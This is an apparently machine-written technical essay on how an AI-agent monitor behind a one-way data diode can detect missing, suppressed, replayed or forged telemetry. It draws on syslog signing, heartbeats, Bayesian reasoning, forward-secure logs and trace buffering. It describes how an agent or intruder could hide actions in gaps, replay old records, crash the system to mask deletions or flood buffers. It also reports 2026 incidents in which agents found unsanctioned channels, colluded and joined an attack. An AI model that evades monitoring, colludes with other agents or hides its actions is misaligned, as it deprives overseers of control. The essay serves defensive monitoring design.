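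Kelsey, Callas and Clemm (2010), in *Signed Syslog Messages*, avoid this problem by sending a separate digest for each record. Syslog is a common format for computers' log messages. In their standard, the sender periodically adds a cryptographically signed "signature block", which contains the digests of up to 99 earlier messages, the number of the first message and the digest count. Each block also includes its own position in the sequence of blocks.

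Suppose three blocks cover messages 1–40, 41–80 and 81–120. If message 57 goes missing, the second block contains a digest that matches nothing the receiver has. If the second block goes missing too, the receiver can still tell that a block is missing because the block counter skips a number in the third. The sender can repeat the blocks in case any are lost. For a system that needs to check most messages within a minute, Kelsey and colleagues suggest starting a new block at least every 30 seconds and re-sending each one five times, with 30 seconds or 100 messages between copies. During recovery, the receiver can also use the digests to check that a record re-sent from a store is the same as the original.

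Restarts complicate the counting because the message numbers and the block counter both start again when the sender reboots. Each block therefore also carries a session number that must increase with every reboot. A sender that can't guarantee this must always use zero. Kelsey and colleagues warn that frequent reboots may leave reviewers unable to verify the order of the messages.

The standard wasn't designed for diodes, and it recommends against UDP. The usual UDP limit for syslog is 480 bytes of data, which leaves room for only nine digests in a block, so one message in ten would be a signature block. The operator of a private link can use larger messages, and roughly 40 SHA-256 digests fit into the 2,048 bytes that the standard requires software to support. With 1,400-byte records, the blocks would add a little under 4% to the data, or about 22% with five re-sends, which is easily manageable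 for the agents' text.

A signature block must contain at least one digest, so a sender with nothing to log sends no blocks. The receiver then can't distinguish a quiet system from a broken link. The signer's certificate may provide a hint, since Kelsey and colleagues suggest re-sending it every 300 seconds or 1,000 messages where UDP is unreliable. However, the receiver of a quiet system's logs could wait five minutes for the next certificate, which is a long time.

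### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a message sent at fixed intervals to show that the sender and the link still work. It is more useful if it includes the latest sequence number for each agent. If a heartbeat gives 88,431 for agent 612 and the receiver's last record is 88,429, the receiver can detect that two records are missing, even if the agent never writes another. At 8 bytes per number, this would add 8 kB to each heartbeat. With one heartbeat a second, the added data would equal 4% of the volume of the agents' text.

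The receiver has to decide how many missed heartbeats should raise an alarm. Suppose the exporter sends one a second, each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going missing, and the alarm sounds after three misses in a row. If the link fails, the third miss comes two to three seconds later, plus whatever allowance the receiver makes for late packets. The chance of losing three particular heartbeats in a row is

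0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a billion.

A run of three misses can begin in any second, so chance alone causes a false alarm about once in a billion seconds, or 32 years. An alarm after two misses would sound about every 12 days, and one after a single miss would sound every 17 minutes.

If each agent has a separate heartbeat, there are 1,000 chances a second for a false alarm. With the same threshold of three misses, one would occur about every 12 days. Waiting for a fourth miss would bring the interval back to 32 years.

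These figures depend on the losses being independent, but losses in the diode tests came in clusters. The clusters were very short. At full speed, 57 packets take less than a millisecond to send, so a burst of that size would rarely hit two heartbeats a second apart. Interruptions that last for seconds matter more, for example when the receiver restarts or its disk stalls. Let *p* be the average share of heartbeats lost and *q* the chance that a heartbeat goes missing if the previous one did. If *q* stays the same throughout an interruption, the average time between alarms after *m* misses, in seconds, is

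T = 1 / [*p*(1 − *q*)*q*ᵐ⁻¹].

Here *p*(1 − *q*) is how often a run of misses begins, and *q*ᵐ⁻¹ is the chance that it lasts at least *m* heartbeats. In the table, the average loss stays at 1 in 1,000 and only the clustering changes.

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Alarm after 3 misses | Alarm after 10 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent losses) | every 32 years | practically never |
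| 10% | every 1.3 days | every 35,000 years |
| 50% | every 2.2 hours | every 12 days |
| 90% | every 3.4 hours | every 7.2 hours |

Even mild clustering shortens the interval between alarms from decades to about a day. A higher threshold helps a lot when interruptions are short, but much less when they typically last ten seconds, as in the bottom row. In that case, the operator would have to wait for 60 misses to reduce the alarms to one every two months, and would then take a minute to notice a dead link.

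Most of the alarms in the lower rows would come from real interruptions that put records at risk but ended without intervention. The receiver could log a gap after three misses and call a person only after 60. Operators should measure how long interruptions last on their own equipment before choosing these numbers, because the average loss rate is a poor guide to duration.

The number of heartbeats that stop at once also helps to locate a fault. If all 1,000 agents' heartbeats stop at once, the likely cause is the exporter, the link or the receiver, and the receiver should raise one alarm instead of 1,000. If only agent 612's heartbeat stops, the fault is probably closer to that agent.

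A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running. If that program is separate from the exporter, it may keep running after the exporter has stopped collecting records. Sending the heartbeat through the same program and queue as the telemetry makes it a better test. Pydiode fills quiet periods with repeated data and padding to keep its sending rate constant. Story and den Besten did this because slower sending sometimes increased packet loss, but it also makes any silence abnormal. At 500 Mbit/s with the largest packets, Pydiode would send about one packet every millisecond. A monitor with spare link capacity could use this kind of traffic to detect a failure much sooner than with a heartbeat every second.

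### What the monitor can do about a gap

The monitor should attach the missing range to any verdict that depends on it. If 21 of agent 612's records are missing right after the agent deleted a directory, "no sabotage found" is too strong a verdict for that hour. The monitor can report that it found no sabotage in the records it received, and list the gap. If someone later restores the records from the exporter's store, the monitor can reassess the hour.

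That recovery usually starts with an alert to the person on call. The alert should include the affected agents, the sequence numbers, the approximate times and the receiver's own count of discarded packets, so that the person knows whether to repair the receiver or phone someone with access to the exporter.

The exporter can't detect when a collector has failed, so it can't switch to a backup, but Claise notes that it can send every message to several collectors from the start. A second collector would cover many failures of the first, and comparing their records would help to find the cause of any gaps. If both lack the same records, the loss probably happened before the data reached either of them.

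The monitor's staff and the watched system's operators can agree in advance on how to handle longer gaps. For example, they might mark any verdict affected by less than a second of missing text, review every gap that may contain a tool call, and have an operator pause the agents through the separate shutdown route if no records arrive for five minutes. A stricter rule that paused all 1,000 agents after any gap might stop their work up to 90 times a year, because a stream with no redundancy could lose a packet every four days at the rate of unexplained loss in the diode tests. A more tolerant rule interrupts less work, but an agent could hide an action in a gap small enough for the monitor to ignore.

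## Telling silence from suppression

When telemetry stops, the operators of a monitor behind a diode have to decide whether to call an engineer or suspect an attack. Suppression, which means deliberately preventing records from being made or from reaching the monitor, can look the same at the receiving end as a loose cable.

### Four causes of silence

If nothing arrives from agent 612 for an hour, the agent may have had no work, the link may have failed, or the exporter may have crashed. An intruder or the agent itself may also be withholding the records.

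A two-way monitor can narrow down the cause of a silence by sending probes. It first contacts the exporter's machine, and a reply rules out a broken link. It then requests the number of agent 612's latest record. If that number matches the last record the monitor holds, the agent has probably been idle. If it is higher, the monitor requests the missing records. It can also check with another machine, such as the server that runs the model. An intruder who controls the exporter can fake its replies, but they have to agree with what every other machine reports, and the intruder doesn't know what the monitor will check next.

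A one-way monitor must infer the cause of silence from what it receives. A gigabit fibre link carries a signal even when there are no packets to send, so the receiver can check for light. Heartbeats can show that the exporter is still running.

| Cause | What reaches a one-way receiver | What a two-way monitor's probes find |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happened | Light, and heartbeats with unchanged record numbers | The exporter replies that it has no new records |
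| The link failed | No light, or damaged packets | No reply |
| The exporter failed | Light but no packets | The machine replies but the exporter doesn't |
| Someone withheld records | Any of the above, or a stream that looks normal | Replies that the intruder controls, unless another machine contradicts them |

Internet providers face a similar problem. *A Cryptographic Study of Secure Internet Measurement* (Goldberg, Xiao and colleagues, 2007) explores ways to detect and locate packet loss when some losses come from congestion or broken links and others from dishonest networks. A dishonest network may hide its losses or blame them on an innocent one. A private fibre involves fewer parties, but the wrong one can still be blamed. For example, the receiver's count of discarded packets may suggest an ordinary overload when someone on the watched system's side deliberately caused it.

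### How much an hour of silence proves

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence:

odds of suppression after silence = odds before × P(silence if suppressed) / P(silence if not suppressed).

Assume that someone suppresses the records in one hour out of 1,000 and that suppression always produces silence. If the agents are often idle, the stream might also be silent in 20% of the hours without suppression. Silence then multiplies the odds of suppression by 1/0.2 = 5, from 1:999 to 5:999, which is a probability of about 0.5%. In a million hours, there would be 1,000 hours of suppression and 199,800 hours of innocent silence.

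Now suppose the exporter sends at a constant rate, so that only faults interrupt an unsuppressed stream, in 0.1% of hours. A silent hour then raises the odds of suppression by a factor of 1,000, to 1,000 to 999. That is a probability of about 50%, because the million hours contain only 999 hours of silence caused by faults. An operator who paused the agents after every silent hour would pause them needlessly about 1,750 times a year with the first stream and nine times with the second.

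These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Chance of suppression in any hour | Suppressed hours that are silent | Innocent hours that are silent | Chance of suppression after a silent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | All | 20% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | All | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | All | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 9% |

The bottom row probably describes intruders most realistically, since they have good reason to keep the stream running. If it is right, an hour without silence is hardly reassuring, because it would lower the chance of suppression only from 0.10% to 0.09%.

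Even at 50%, the monitor can't tell a fault from an attack. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper on checking AI agreements between rival states. Cheaters have less to fear from detection if they can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, but if inspectors treat every bug as cheating, false alarms will quickly destroy the agreement. Cankaya suggests testing the system beforehand to learn what its ordinary faults look like, and agreeing on a series of steps for investigating anomalies that must end in a finding of either error or malice. A company that monitors its own agents could do the same. An engineer might check the receiver first, then someone else would inspect the exporter in person, and the agents would stay paused until one of the two people found the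 cause.

Alerting software also needs a rule for missing data. Google Cloud's *Behavior of metric-based alerting policies* describes how its alerting policies replace missing data points. If a rule filled gaps with normal values, an intruder could prevent an alarm by stopping the data, so a missing telemetry value should count as a fault.

### Constant-rate sending and its price

The calculation favours a stream that an honest system almost never interrupts. To produce one, the exporter sends fixed-size packets at fixed intervals and, like Pydiode, sends padding when it has no records. If it also encrypts every packet, someone watching the link can't tell records from padding and so can't drop only the records.

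Padding the stream to a constant rate means the exporter has to send at close to its peak rate all the time. The 1,000 agents in the earlier example produce 200 kB a second on average. If their peaks are five times as high, the constant rate is 1 MB a second, or 86 GB a day instead of 17 GB. That is only 0.8% of a gigabit link, and the receiver can discard the padding before it stores anything.

A lower rate saves bandwidth but delays records. At 300 kB a second, a ten-second peak would leave 7 MB waiting. A record written at the end of the peak would reach the monitor 23 seconds late, and the exporter would need 70 seconds to clear the backlog. For a monitor meant to catch a fast-moving agent, the shorter delay justifies the extra bandwidth.

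Recordings of a model's internal activity are harder to send at a constant rate. If they averaged 40 MB a second and peaked at 200 MB a second, the peak would exceed the link's capacity of 125 MB a second. The operator could buy a faster link, or send only text and tool calls at a constant rate and let the recordings vary, but then silence in the recordings would be much weaker evidence of suppression.

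Padding can't eliminate innocent silence, because cables and computers still fail. An intruder who controls the exporter can also send padding in place of records. This is riskier for the intruder if the exporter signs the record numbers in its heartbeats, because a false number would stay in the monitor's files, where later evidence may contradict it.

### Forward-secure logs

A forward-secure log prevents an intruder from rewriting records that the exporter made before the intrusion. The exporter and the monitor start with the same secret key, *K*₀, which someone installs by hand because the two machines can't negotiate one across a diode. For each record, the exporter uses the current key to compute a tag, a short code that nobody can produce without the key. It then puts the key through a one-way function *H* and erases the old one:

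tagᵢ = MAC(*K*ᵢ, recordᵢ), and *K*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*K*ᵢ).

MAC stands for message authentication code. The monitor can work out every key from *K*₀ and check every tag. An intruder who takes over just before record 5,000 finds *K*₅₀₀₀ and can compute all later keys, but can't run the function backwards to get *K*₄₉₉₉. The check will therefore catch any change the intruder makes to an earlier record.

An intruder can't reach records that have already crossed a diode. Forward security matters for those still on the exporter's side, especially in the store from which an operator re-sends data after an outage. Suppose an intruder takes over the exporter at 02:20, during the earlier outage from 02:10 to 02:25. When the operator re-sends the missing 15 minutes, the intruder can't have altered the first ten without leaving invalid tags. The records from the last five could be forgeries, but their tags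 will be valid too, so the monitor can't tell from the tags when the takeover happened.

An intruder can also delete records from the end of the log. As *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) explains, the remaining tags stay valid, so forward security alone doesn't reveal the loss. One remedy is an additional tag that covers the whole file. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) instead adopts SealFS, a file system that gradually uses up a long secret key. A separate security device tracks how much of the key SealFS has used, and verification fails if someone shortens the log. Across a diode, the receiver has its own copy of the log, so the intruder can hide only records that haven't yet been sent.

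An attacker can use a crash to hide the deletion of log records, because a computer that fails suddenly may lose its latest records anyway. According to *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*, earlier researchers found that every secure log at the time was vulnerable to this. A later system, SLiC, resists a simple form of the attack by encrypting and shuffling the entries. A monitor should therefore treat a crash just after a suspicious action as possible suppression, even if the exporter restarts normally.

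Designers also have to choose between quick checks and precise ones. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) describe QuickLog2, which combines the tags for all records into a single value. This speeds up verification but detects tampering only coarsely. Separate tags are more useful for investigating one deletion by one agent, because the monitor can still rely on the records around a damaged one.

### PillarBox

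Even a forward-secure log can lose its most important alert if an intruder blocks one transmission. *PillarBox* (Bowers, Hart and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem for the security alerts that a company's computers send to a central system. It notes that advanced malware can suppress or alter these alerts undetectably, and that someone who only watches the network can learn which actions trigger them.

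PillarBox stores each alert in a fixed-size buffer on the computer, protects it with forward-secure keys and repeatedly sends the whole buffer in encrypted form. Each alert therefore crosses the network many times before newer ones overwrite it. A transmission with no new alerts looks the same as one with several, so an intruder can't tell whether an action has set off an alarm. The idea suits a diode because it doesn't depend on acknowledgements.

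Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 alerts of 1 kB each and the exporter sends the whole buffer every ten seconds. This uses 100 kB a second, half as much as the agents' text. If the watched system produces one alert a second, each alert stays in the buffer for nearly 17 minutes and crosses the link about 100 times. A receiver that was down for 15 minutes would miss nothing. But a flood of more than 1,000 alerts between two transmissions could push out some that had never been sent. The flood itself would be suspicious, and the operator could reserve part of the buffer for the most serious alerts.

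PillarBox works only if the computer detects the intrusion and stores the alert before the intruder gains enough control to prevent it. Bowers and colleagues report that this worked in experiments with real-time alerts about attacks on the alerting system itself, with little overhead. But PillarBox only protects alerts that have been generated, so it can't help if an agent does something that no alerting rule covers, or if the intruder already controls the software that generates the alerts.

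### Putting the exporter out of reach

Forward-secure keys and repeated buffers protect records made before a takeover. Protecting later records requires putting the exporter somewhere the intruder doesn't control. *Accountability of Things* (2023), on smart-device logs, notes that a remote logging service can't detect records suppressed before they are sent, for example when someone selectively blocks a compromised device's communications.

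Protecting the logging program alone doesn't fully protect the logs. Sato and Yamauchi explain that logs must pass through the kernel, the core of the operating system, on their way out of a computer, and malware there can alter them. They collect logs from outside the virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others, so software inside it can't simply turn off the logging.

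For AI agents, a gateway between the model and its tools could do a similar job. The gateway would number and record each tool call before passing it on. If agent 612 tried to delete a directory, the gateway would send the record before the deletion began. An agent that stopped the gateway would also lose its tools. However, accidental gateway failures would stop the agents too. A gateway that was down 0.1% of the time would stop them for about nine hours a year.

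Cankaya's design puts a network tap on the cable to copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI servers. The tap sends the verifier a hash (digest) of each portion, which commits the operator to the data without revealing them. It contains no software that an attacker could reprogram. If an attacker turned the tap off, the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped, so hiding traffic would require making the tap produce plausible false hashes. A monitor that reads agents' text would need the traffic as well as the hashes.

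A gateway or tap records only what passes through it. Cankaya assumes that the servers can't communicate by any other route, but OpenAI's incidents in 2026 showed that agents sometimes find one. Deleting a file within a server may also leave no trace on the server's network cable. The people who administer the gateway can still suppress its records, so they shouldn't also run the agents.

### A second source

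A monitor can also compare the telemetry with measurements from a device that the exporter doesn't control. This doesn't need a return path, but the second device needs its own one-way link.

Suppose the agents' servers draw 40 kW when idle and 100 kW when busy. If the exporter reports that every agent is idle while an independent meter reads 100 kW, one of them must be wrong. But power is a crude measure. One agent in 1,000 accounts for about 60 W, which would probably be lost in normal variation, and an intruder could run useless work to keep the reading steady. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it would be difficult to classify what chips are doing from measures such as power consumption if a well-resourced state wanted to mislead inspectors. They consider it more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the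 code, which would let the inspectors collect correctly labelled examples.

Network counters are more precise for some purposes. If a switch counts 5 GB sent to outside addresses and the telemetry accounts for only 3 GB, someone has to explain the other 2 GB. Comparing the totals would reveal a large unrecorded transfer, but not a short message or a deleted directory.

Scher and Thiergart also describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. Verifiers check the register, then work out whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a violation. This suits finding a secret training run, which needs a lot of computing. Sabotage by one agent may take a few seconds of chip time, so it would fall within any realistic margin of error.

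Silence from two streams is much stronger evidence of suppression than silence from one. If two independent streams are each innocently silent in 0.1% of hours, both will be innocently silent in about one hour in a million. With the earlier prior odds and an intruder who silences both, the probability of suppression when both go quiet rises to 99.9%. Real streams are rarely independent, however. The probability falls to 99% if 1% of innocent outages affect both streams, perhaps because they share a power supply, and to 67% if half do. It's worth paying for separate power, cables and administrators before adding a third stream that shares all of them with the first two.

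### Freshness and replay

All these checks can fail if the monitor accepts old telemetry as new. On a two-way link, the monitor can send the watched system a random number, called a nonce, and require a reply that depends on it, which nobody could have recorded in advance.

Cankaya describes a more demanding version for AI hardware, in which a verifier requests data from unpredictable locations in a server's memory and times the reply. The server can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, but fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so a slow reply would suggest that the data are somewhere else. Cankaya doesn't know of anyone who has demonstrated this between servers, and it can't work across a diode that blocks the request.

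The receiver can still reject replays from an intruder who can only copy packets from the fibre and resend them, because it has already received their sequence numbers. Changing the numbers would require new tags, which the intruder can't compute without the key. But someone who controls the exporter has the current key, and can send yesterday's records with new numbers, new times and valid tags. If the agents do similar work every day, the monitor might not detect this for some time.

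Timestamps don't rule out replay, because the intruder controls the exporter's clock and the receiver's clock shows only when a packet arrived. Cankaya omits timestamps from the taps' messages because the last digits could carry hidden information, and has the receiving parties record arrival times instead. Outside timestamping services, which *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) discusses in connection with audit trails for AI agents, can certify that a record existed by a certain time. This helps catch someone who invents a record and backdates it, but it doesn't rule out replay, because a replayed record also existed by the certified time. Using such a service also requires trusting whoever runs it.

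A public randomness beacon can provide the other limit. It publishes an unpredictable number at regular intervals, say once a minute, and the exporter includes the latest number when it computes each tag. If a packet with the 14:05 number arrives at 14:05:20, the exporter must have made the tag within those 20 seconds. The records inside could still be old, because an intruder can combine yesterday's text with today's number.

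Both sides could also use the beacon's number to select 100 blocks of the model's weights, the values that determine how the model behaves. The exporter would send a digest of those blocks, and the monitor would compare it with one from its own copy. Nobody could prepare the digest before the beacon published its number. This is a reasonable substitute for a routine challenge, but the monitor can't direct it at something suspicious. The timing is also far too loose to show where the data are stored, because twenty seconds is ten million times as long as the two microseconds needed to fetch them from another server.

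The watched system also needs an inbound link to receive the beacon's numbers. A second diode pointing inward, with a simple program that accepts only numbers of the right length, would limit the danger. The monitor's staff should have no control over this link, because it would become a return path if someone on their side could choose or alter the numbers.

### Complete records and true ones

If agent 612's records have no gaps, their tags are valid and every packet includes a fresh beacon number, the monitor has good evidence that it received everything the exporter recorded. But the records may still be false. The agent may have described the files it deleted as temporary when they were someone's backups, or an intruder may have given the exporter false data before it computed the tags. The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 involved spoofed transcripts, so this is a practical concern.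 The records could also all be accurate but leave out the most important event.

Cankaya's design treats missing data differently from outputs that can't be reproduced. The operator keeps the data behind each hash and must produce them if the verifier picks that hash for inspection. If the data are missing or don't match the hash, the operator has failed the test. If the data match but re-running the model doesn't reproduce the recorded output, the operator may have lied about the work or there may be a technical fault, so the result calls for an investigation.

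A monitor that checks random samples can find false records by picking records from the telemetry and comparing them with independent evidence. This will never reveal omitted records, because they aren't in the telemetry. To find omissions, the monitor has to sample from the independent evidence, such as a list of tool calls recorded by a network tap, and look for the matching telemetry.

Cankaya gives the chance of finding at least one flaw as

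P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where *p* is the share of flawed items and *n* is the number checked. If the exporter left out 1% of the tool calls on the tap's list, checking 300 of them would reveal an omission 95% of the time. If it left out 0.1%, the same number of checks would succeed only 26% of the time, and the monitor would need about 3,000 to get back to 95%. If it left out a single call in a million, those 3,000 checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding it, so where the tap's list is complete, the monitor should compare every call and not rely on samples.

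## Sending everything in advance versus asking for context

A monitor can have complete, genuine records and still be unable to interpret them. The record of agent 612's deletion gives the directory's name and the time, but not whether the files were a user's only copy or whether another agent suggested deleting them. A two-way monitor can start from a short summary and request such details later. Without a return path, the exporter has to send these details in advance for every action, because nobody knows yet which actions will matter.

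### How much there is to send

The agents' text, at 200 kB a second, is the smallest part. The largest is the model's internal activity. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers, and each passes on 16,384 numbers. At 2 bytes a number, one token produces

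126 × 16,384 × 2 = 4,128,768 bytes, or about 4.1 MB.

The token itself takes 4 bytes, so the full recording is about a million times as large as the text. Together, the 1,000 agents write 50,000 tokens a second, which would produce 206 GB of activations a second. The true figure is higher, because a model also computes activations for every token it reads, and each layer produces intermediate values that this calculation leaves out.

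Most of the context a monitor would request lies between these extremes. The table uses invented but plausible figures for the files agents read, their tool outputs and their disk contents.

| Record | Assumption | Average rate | Volume a day | Gigabit links needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' text | 50 tokens a second per agent | 200 kB/s | 17 GB | 0.002 |
| Tool outputs | 20 kB per agent every ten seconds | 2 MB/s | 173 GB | 0.02 |
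| Files read | 1 MB per agent every minute | 17 MB/s | 1.4 TB | 0.13 |
| Changes to agents' disks | 100 MB per agent every hour | 28 MB/s | 2.4 TB | 0.22 |
| Full copies of agents' disks | 10 GB per agent every hour | 2.8 GB/s | 240 TB | 22 |
| Activations from one layer | Every token the agents write | 1.6 GB/s | 142 TB | 13 |
| Activations from all layers | Every token the agents write | 206 GB/s | 18 PB | 1,650 |

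The first four kinds of record total 47 MB a second, or 4 TB a day. They would use 37% of a gigabit link, which leaves room to send everything twice. But if their peaks are five times the average, as in the earlier example, a peak would need nearly twice the link's capacity. The exporter would then have to send tool calls first and delay the disk changes.

Agents on the same project often read the same files, so the exporter can send each version of a file once and refer to it afterwards by its digest. If nine in ten reads are of files already sent, the volume of files falls from 17 MB a second to less than 2. On a one-way link, a receiver that missed a file can't request it again and can't interpret later references to it, so the exporter should resend popular files from time to time.

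Hourly copies of the disks won't include a file that an agent created at 14:10 and deleted at 14:40. A gateway that controls the agents' tools could list a directory's contents just before it allows a deletion. A list of 1,000 files might take up 100 kB, far less than a copy of the disk, but the gateway will make the list only if its designers thought of deletions.

A monitor that could request context would need much less data. Suppose it investigates 100 incidents a day and requests an hour of one agent's text, tool outputs and files for each. That is 68 MB per incident and 6.8 GB a day, less than 0.2% of the 4 TB that the exporter would otherwise send.

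Asking for context saves space on the link and in the monitor's storage, but someone on the watched system's side still has to keep the 4 TB until a request comes. An intruder there can delete records in the meantime, or see which ones the monitor asks for. These risks are a good reason to send records in advance whenever they fit comfortably on the link, even if a return path exists.

Activations are too large for the link, so the exporter has to reduce them. Even one layer would fill 13 links if sent for every token. The 40 MB a second assumed earlier for recordings of internal activity would cover one layer for about one token in 41. The exporter could also run probes itself and send only their scores. Ten 2-byte scores per token come to 1 MB a second, but if researchers later develop a better probe, they can't apply it to earlier activity.

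A monitor with its own copy of the model could recompute activations from the text instead. It would need the exact version of the model and everything the agent had read, and the results might still differ slightly from the originals. Recomputing one agent's hour of output would produce 743 GB of activations, none of which would have to cross the link. The monitor could analyse and then discard them. Complete text, tool outputs and files are therefore more valuable than their size suggests.

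### Triggers and buffers at the exporter

When the exporter can't send everything, it needs a rule for choosing what to send. One option is a trigger, which sends extra detail when a specified event happens. For example, if an agent deletes more than 100 files, the exporter might send the directory's contents and a recording of the agent's last ten minutes. An agent that deletes 99 files won't set off this trigger, nor will one that overwrites the files with zeros, unless the rule also covers overwriting.

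A trigger can send earlier data only if the exporter has kept them. The usual method is a ring buffer, a store of fixed size in which new data overwrite the oldest. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to large online services, where a single user's request may pass through dozens of machines. Engineers diagnose faults from a trace, a record of everything the machines did for one request. Tracing every request takes a lot of resources, so companies usually decide at random whether to trace each request when it arrives. Some trace as few as one in 100,000, so they rarely have a trace of a request that later fails.

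In the tracing system Hindsight, each machine records every request in its own memory but sends nothing at first. When a program detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow response, it fires a trigger. A coordinator then follows pointers that the request left on each machine to find every machine that handled it, and has them send their parts of the trace to a central collector. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a dashcam that saves the last hour of footage after a sudden jolt.

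Hindsight's evaluation used a benchmark of 93 connected services modelled on data from Alibaba, with 1% of requests marked at random as worth keeping.

| Method | Marked requests with a complete trace | Peak network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Choose 1% of requests on arrival | About 1% | 1.4 MB/s |
| Send all traces and choose afterwards | About 100% at 1,000 requests a second, 71% at 2,000 and 28% at 3,000 | 78 MB/s |
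| Hindsight | 99–100% at every load | 2.6 MB/s |

Sending everything failed under load. The network and the collector couldn't keep up, so the senders dropped parts of many traces. A system that sends 47 MB a second to a single receiver could have the same problem. Hindsight did far better and reduced the service's peak throughput by less than 3.5%.

However, the result measures retrieval, not detection. The experimenters fired a trigger for every marked request, so the test couldn't show whether a rule would have recognised the important requests. In separate tests they used real symptoms, such as errors and slow responses. Software can easily detect these, but sabotage by an agent may produce no error.

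A trigger also has to fire before the data disappear. With a 100 MB buffer on each machine, Hindsight recovered over 90% of complete traces when the trigger fired up to 3 seconds late, but less than 20% at 6.4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues recommend a 1 GB buffer, which would hold about a minute of data. The buffer that is overwritten soonest sets the limit, because a trace is incomplete once any machine overwrites its part.

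A 1 TB buffer for the 1,000 agents would hold five seconds of activations from all layers, or ten minutes from one layer. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitoring system took up to 15 minutes to flag the breach, so a ten-minute buffer might already have lost the activations from the start of the breach. Sending the whole buffer would take three and a half hours on a link that was also carrying the other 47 MB a second. Sending only the suspicious agent's share, about 1 GB, would take 13 seconds, but would require deciding immediately which agent matters.

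As with PillarBox's buffer, a flood of data could push out the evidence. Separate buffers would stop an agent from erasing other agents' records, but not its own. An agent could also fill the link by firing harmless triggers. Giving each trigger a share of the capacity might help. Hindsight did this in tests by Zhang and colleagues, and it captured nearly all the traces for two rarer triggers even though a faulty trigger fired on half of all requests.

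Hindsight can work across a diode if the coordinator and all the machines it contacts are on the watched system's side, so that only the chosen traces have to cross. That side can still request traces after the fact, but the monitor cannot, because the diode would block its triggers. If a suspicion first arose on the monitor's side, perhaps from comparing several agents over a day, the monitor could not have the buffered traces sent.

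Zhang and colleagues also found that the cause of a problem may lie outside the request that shows the symptom. In a test with a file-storage system, a slow request fired a trigger that also collected the ten requests before it, including the resource-intensive one that had caused the delay. Similarly, if agent 612 deleted the directory because agent 340 told it to, a trigger that releases only agent 612's records will leave out the explanation. Someone has to decide beforehand how many neighbouring requests or agents to include.

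### Sampling

Random sampling avoids having to define what is suspicious. If the exporter sends full detail for a random 5% of agent-hours, nobody can evade the choice by learning a rule. But when the monitor investigates a particular hour, the detail will be missing 95% of the time. If an incident involves three agents and the exporter samples each independently, the chance of having all three is

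0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%, or one in 8,000.

The exporter can improve this by sending every agent's detail for chosen whole hours, which brings the chance back to 5% for an incident that fits within one hour. The link would have to handle the full volume during each chosen hour, or the exporter would have to store that hour's data and send it slowly.

The sample of activations has to be tiny. Half of a gigabit link could carry activations from all layers for 15 tokens a second, less than a third of what one agent writes. Such a sample is useful for training probes or estimating how often something happens across the group, but it would almost never contain the particular moment an investigator wants.

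### Layered summaries

A layered summary describes everything briefly and adds detail where the exporter judges it important. NASA tried this on Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched in October 1998 to test new technology. Engineers normally monitored a spacecraft by downloading its measurements every day or several times a week, which took up their time and the few large antennas that could receive the data. In *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations*, Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues considered it impractical to store all the performance data between contacts, and thought that sending it all after a problem would take too long.

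Their alternative was a beacon. Software on the spacecraft assessed its condition and sent one of four radio tones, which smaller antennas could pick up. The tones meant that everything was normal, that engineers should make contact when convenient, that they should make contact within a certain time, or that there was an emergency. If the tone called for contact, engineers would schedule a session on a large antenna and receive a summary of events since the previous session.

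In *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, DeCoste, Finley and colleagues describe the layers of that summary. The spacecraft would first send an overview, then detailed data from "episodes" in which a measurement had crossed an alarm limit, then occasional snapshots of every measurement, and finally any data that engineers had chosen in advance. Each episode would also include readings from related sensors and from shortly before the alarm.

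Choosing the limits was difficult. Soon after the engineers turned the software on, several measurements set off alarms because the limits were in different units from the stored data. Later, temperatures fell below their limits as the spacecraft moved away from the Sun. Turning the spacecraft to take navigation pictures also caused false alarms by moving temperature and power readings outside their normal ranges. DeCoste and colleagues report that engineers sent the spacecraft corrected files of limits many times, which they could not have done across a diode.

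The designers also misjudged how much detail to include. They limited each episode to ten samples, two minutes apart, because they feared that repeated alarms would overflow the memory set aside for telemetry. The flight team found this too sparse. For the next version of the software, the designers planned 20 samples, six seconds apart, and a limit on how many episodes one measurement could produce.

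The experiment is limited evidence for how well a summary can replace full data. The tones worked in repeated tests, but the mission did not rely on the summaries to determine the spacecraft's condition during its main phase. The experiment does show how much a summary depends on corrections after launch, even though the engineers knew the spacecraft well and did not have to guard against deliberately misleading data.

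For AI agents, the exporter might send one line for each tool call and include full outputs only for calls that a program on its side rates as risky. That program could be a language model, which would handle unexpected events better than a fixed limit but could leave important details out of its summaries. A monitor that receives only a summary cannot check it against the underlying records, so it cannot detect the omission.

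### An investigation that depended on requests

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face ran into the drawbacks of both sending everything in advance and asking for context. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

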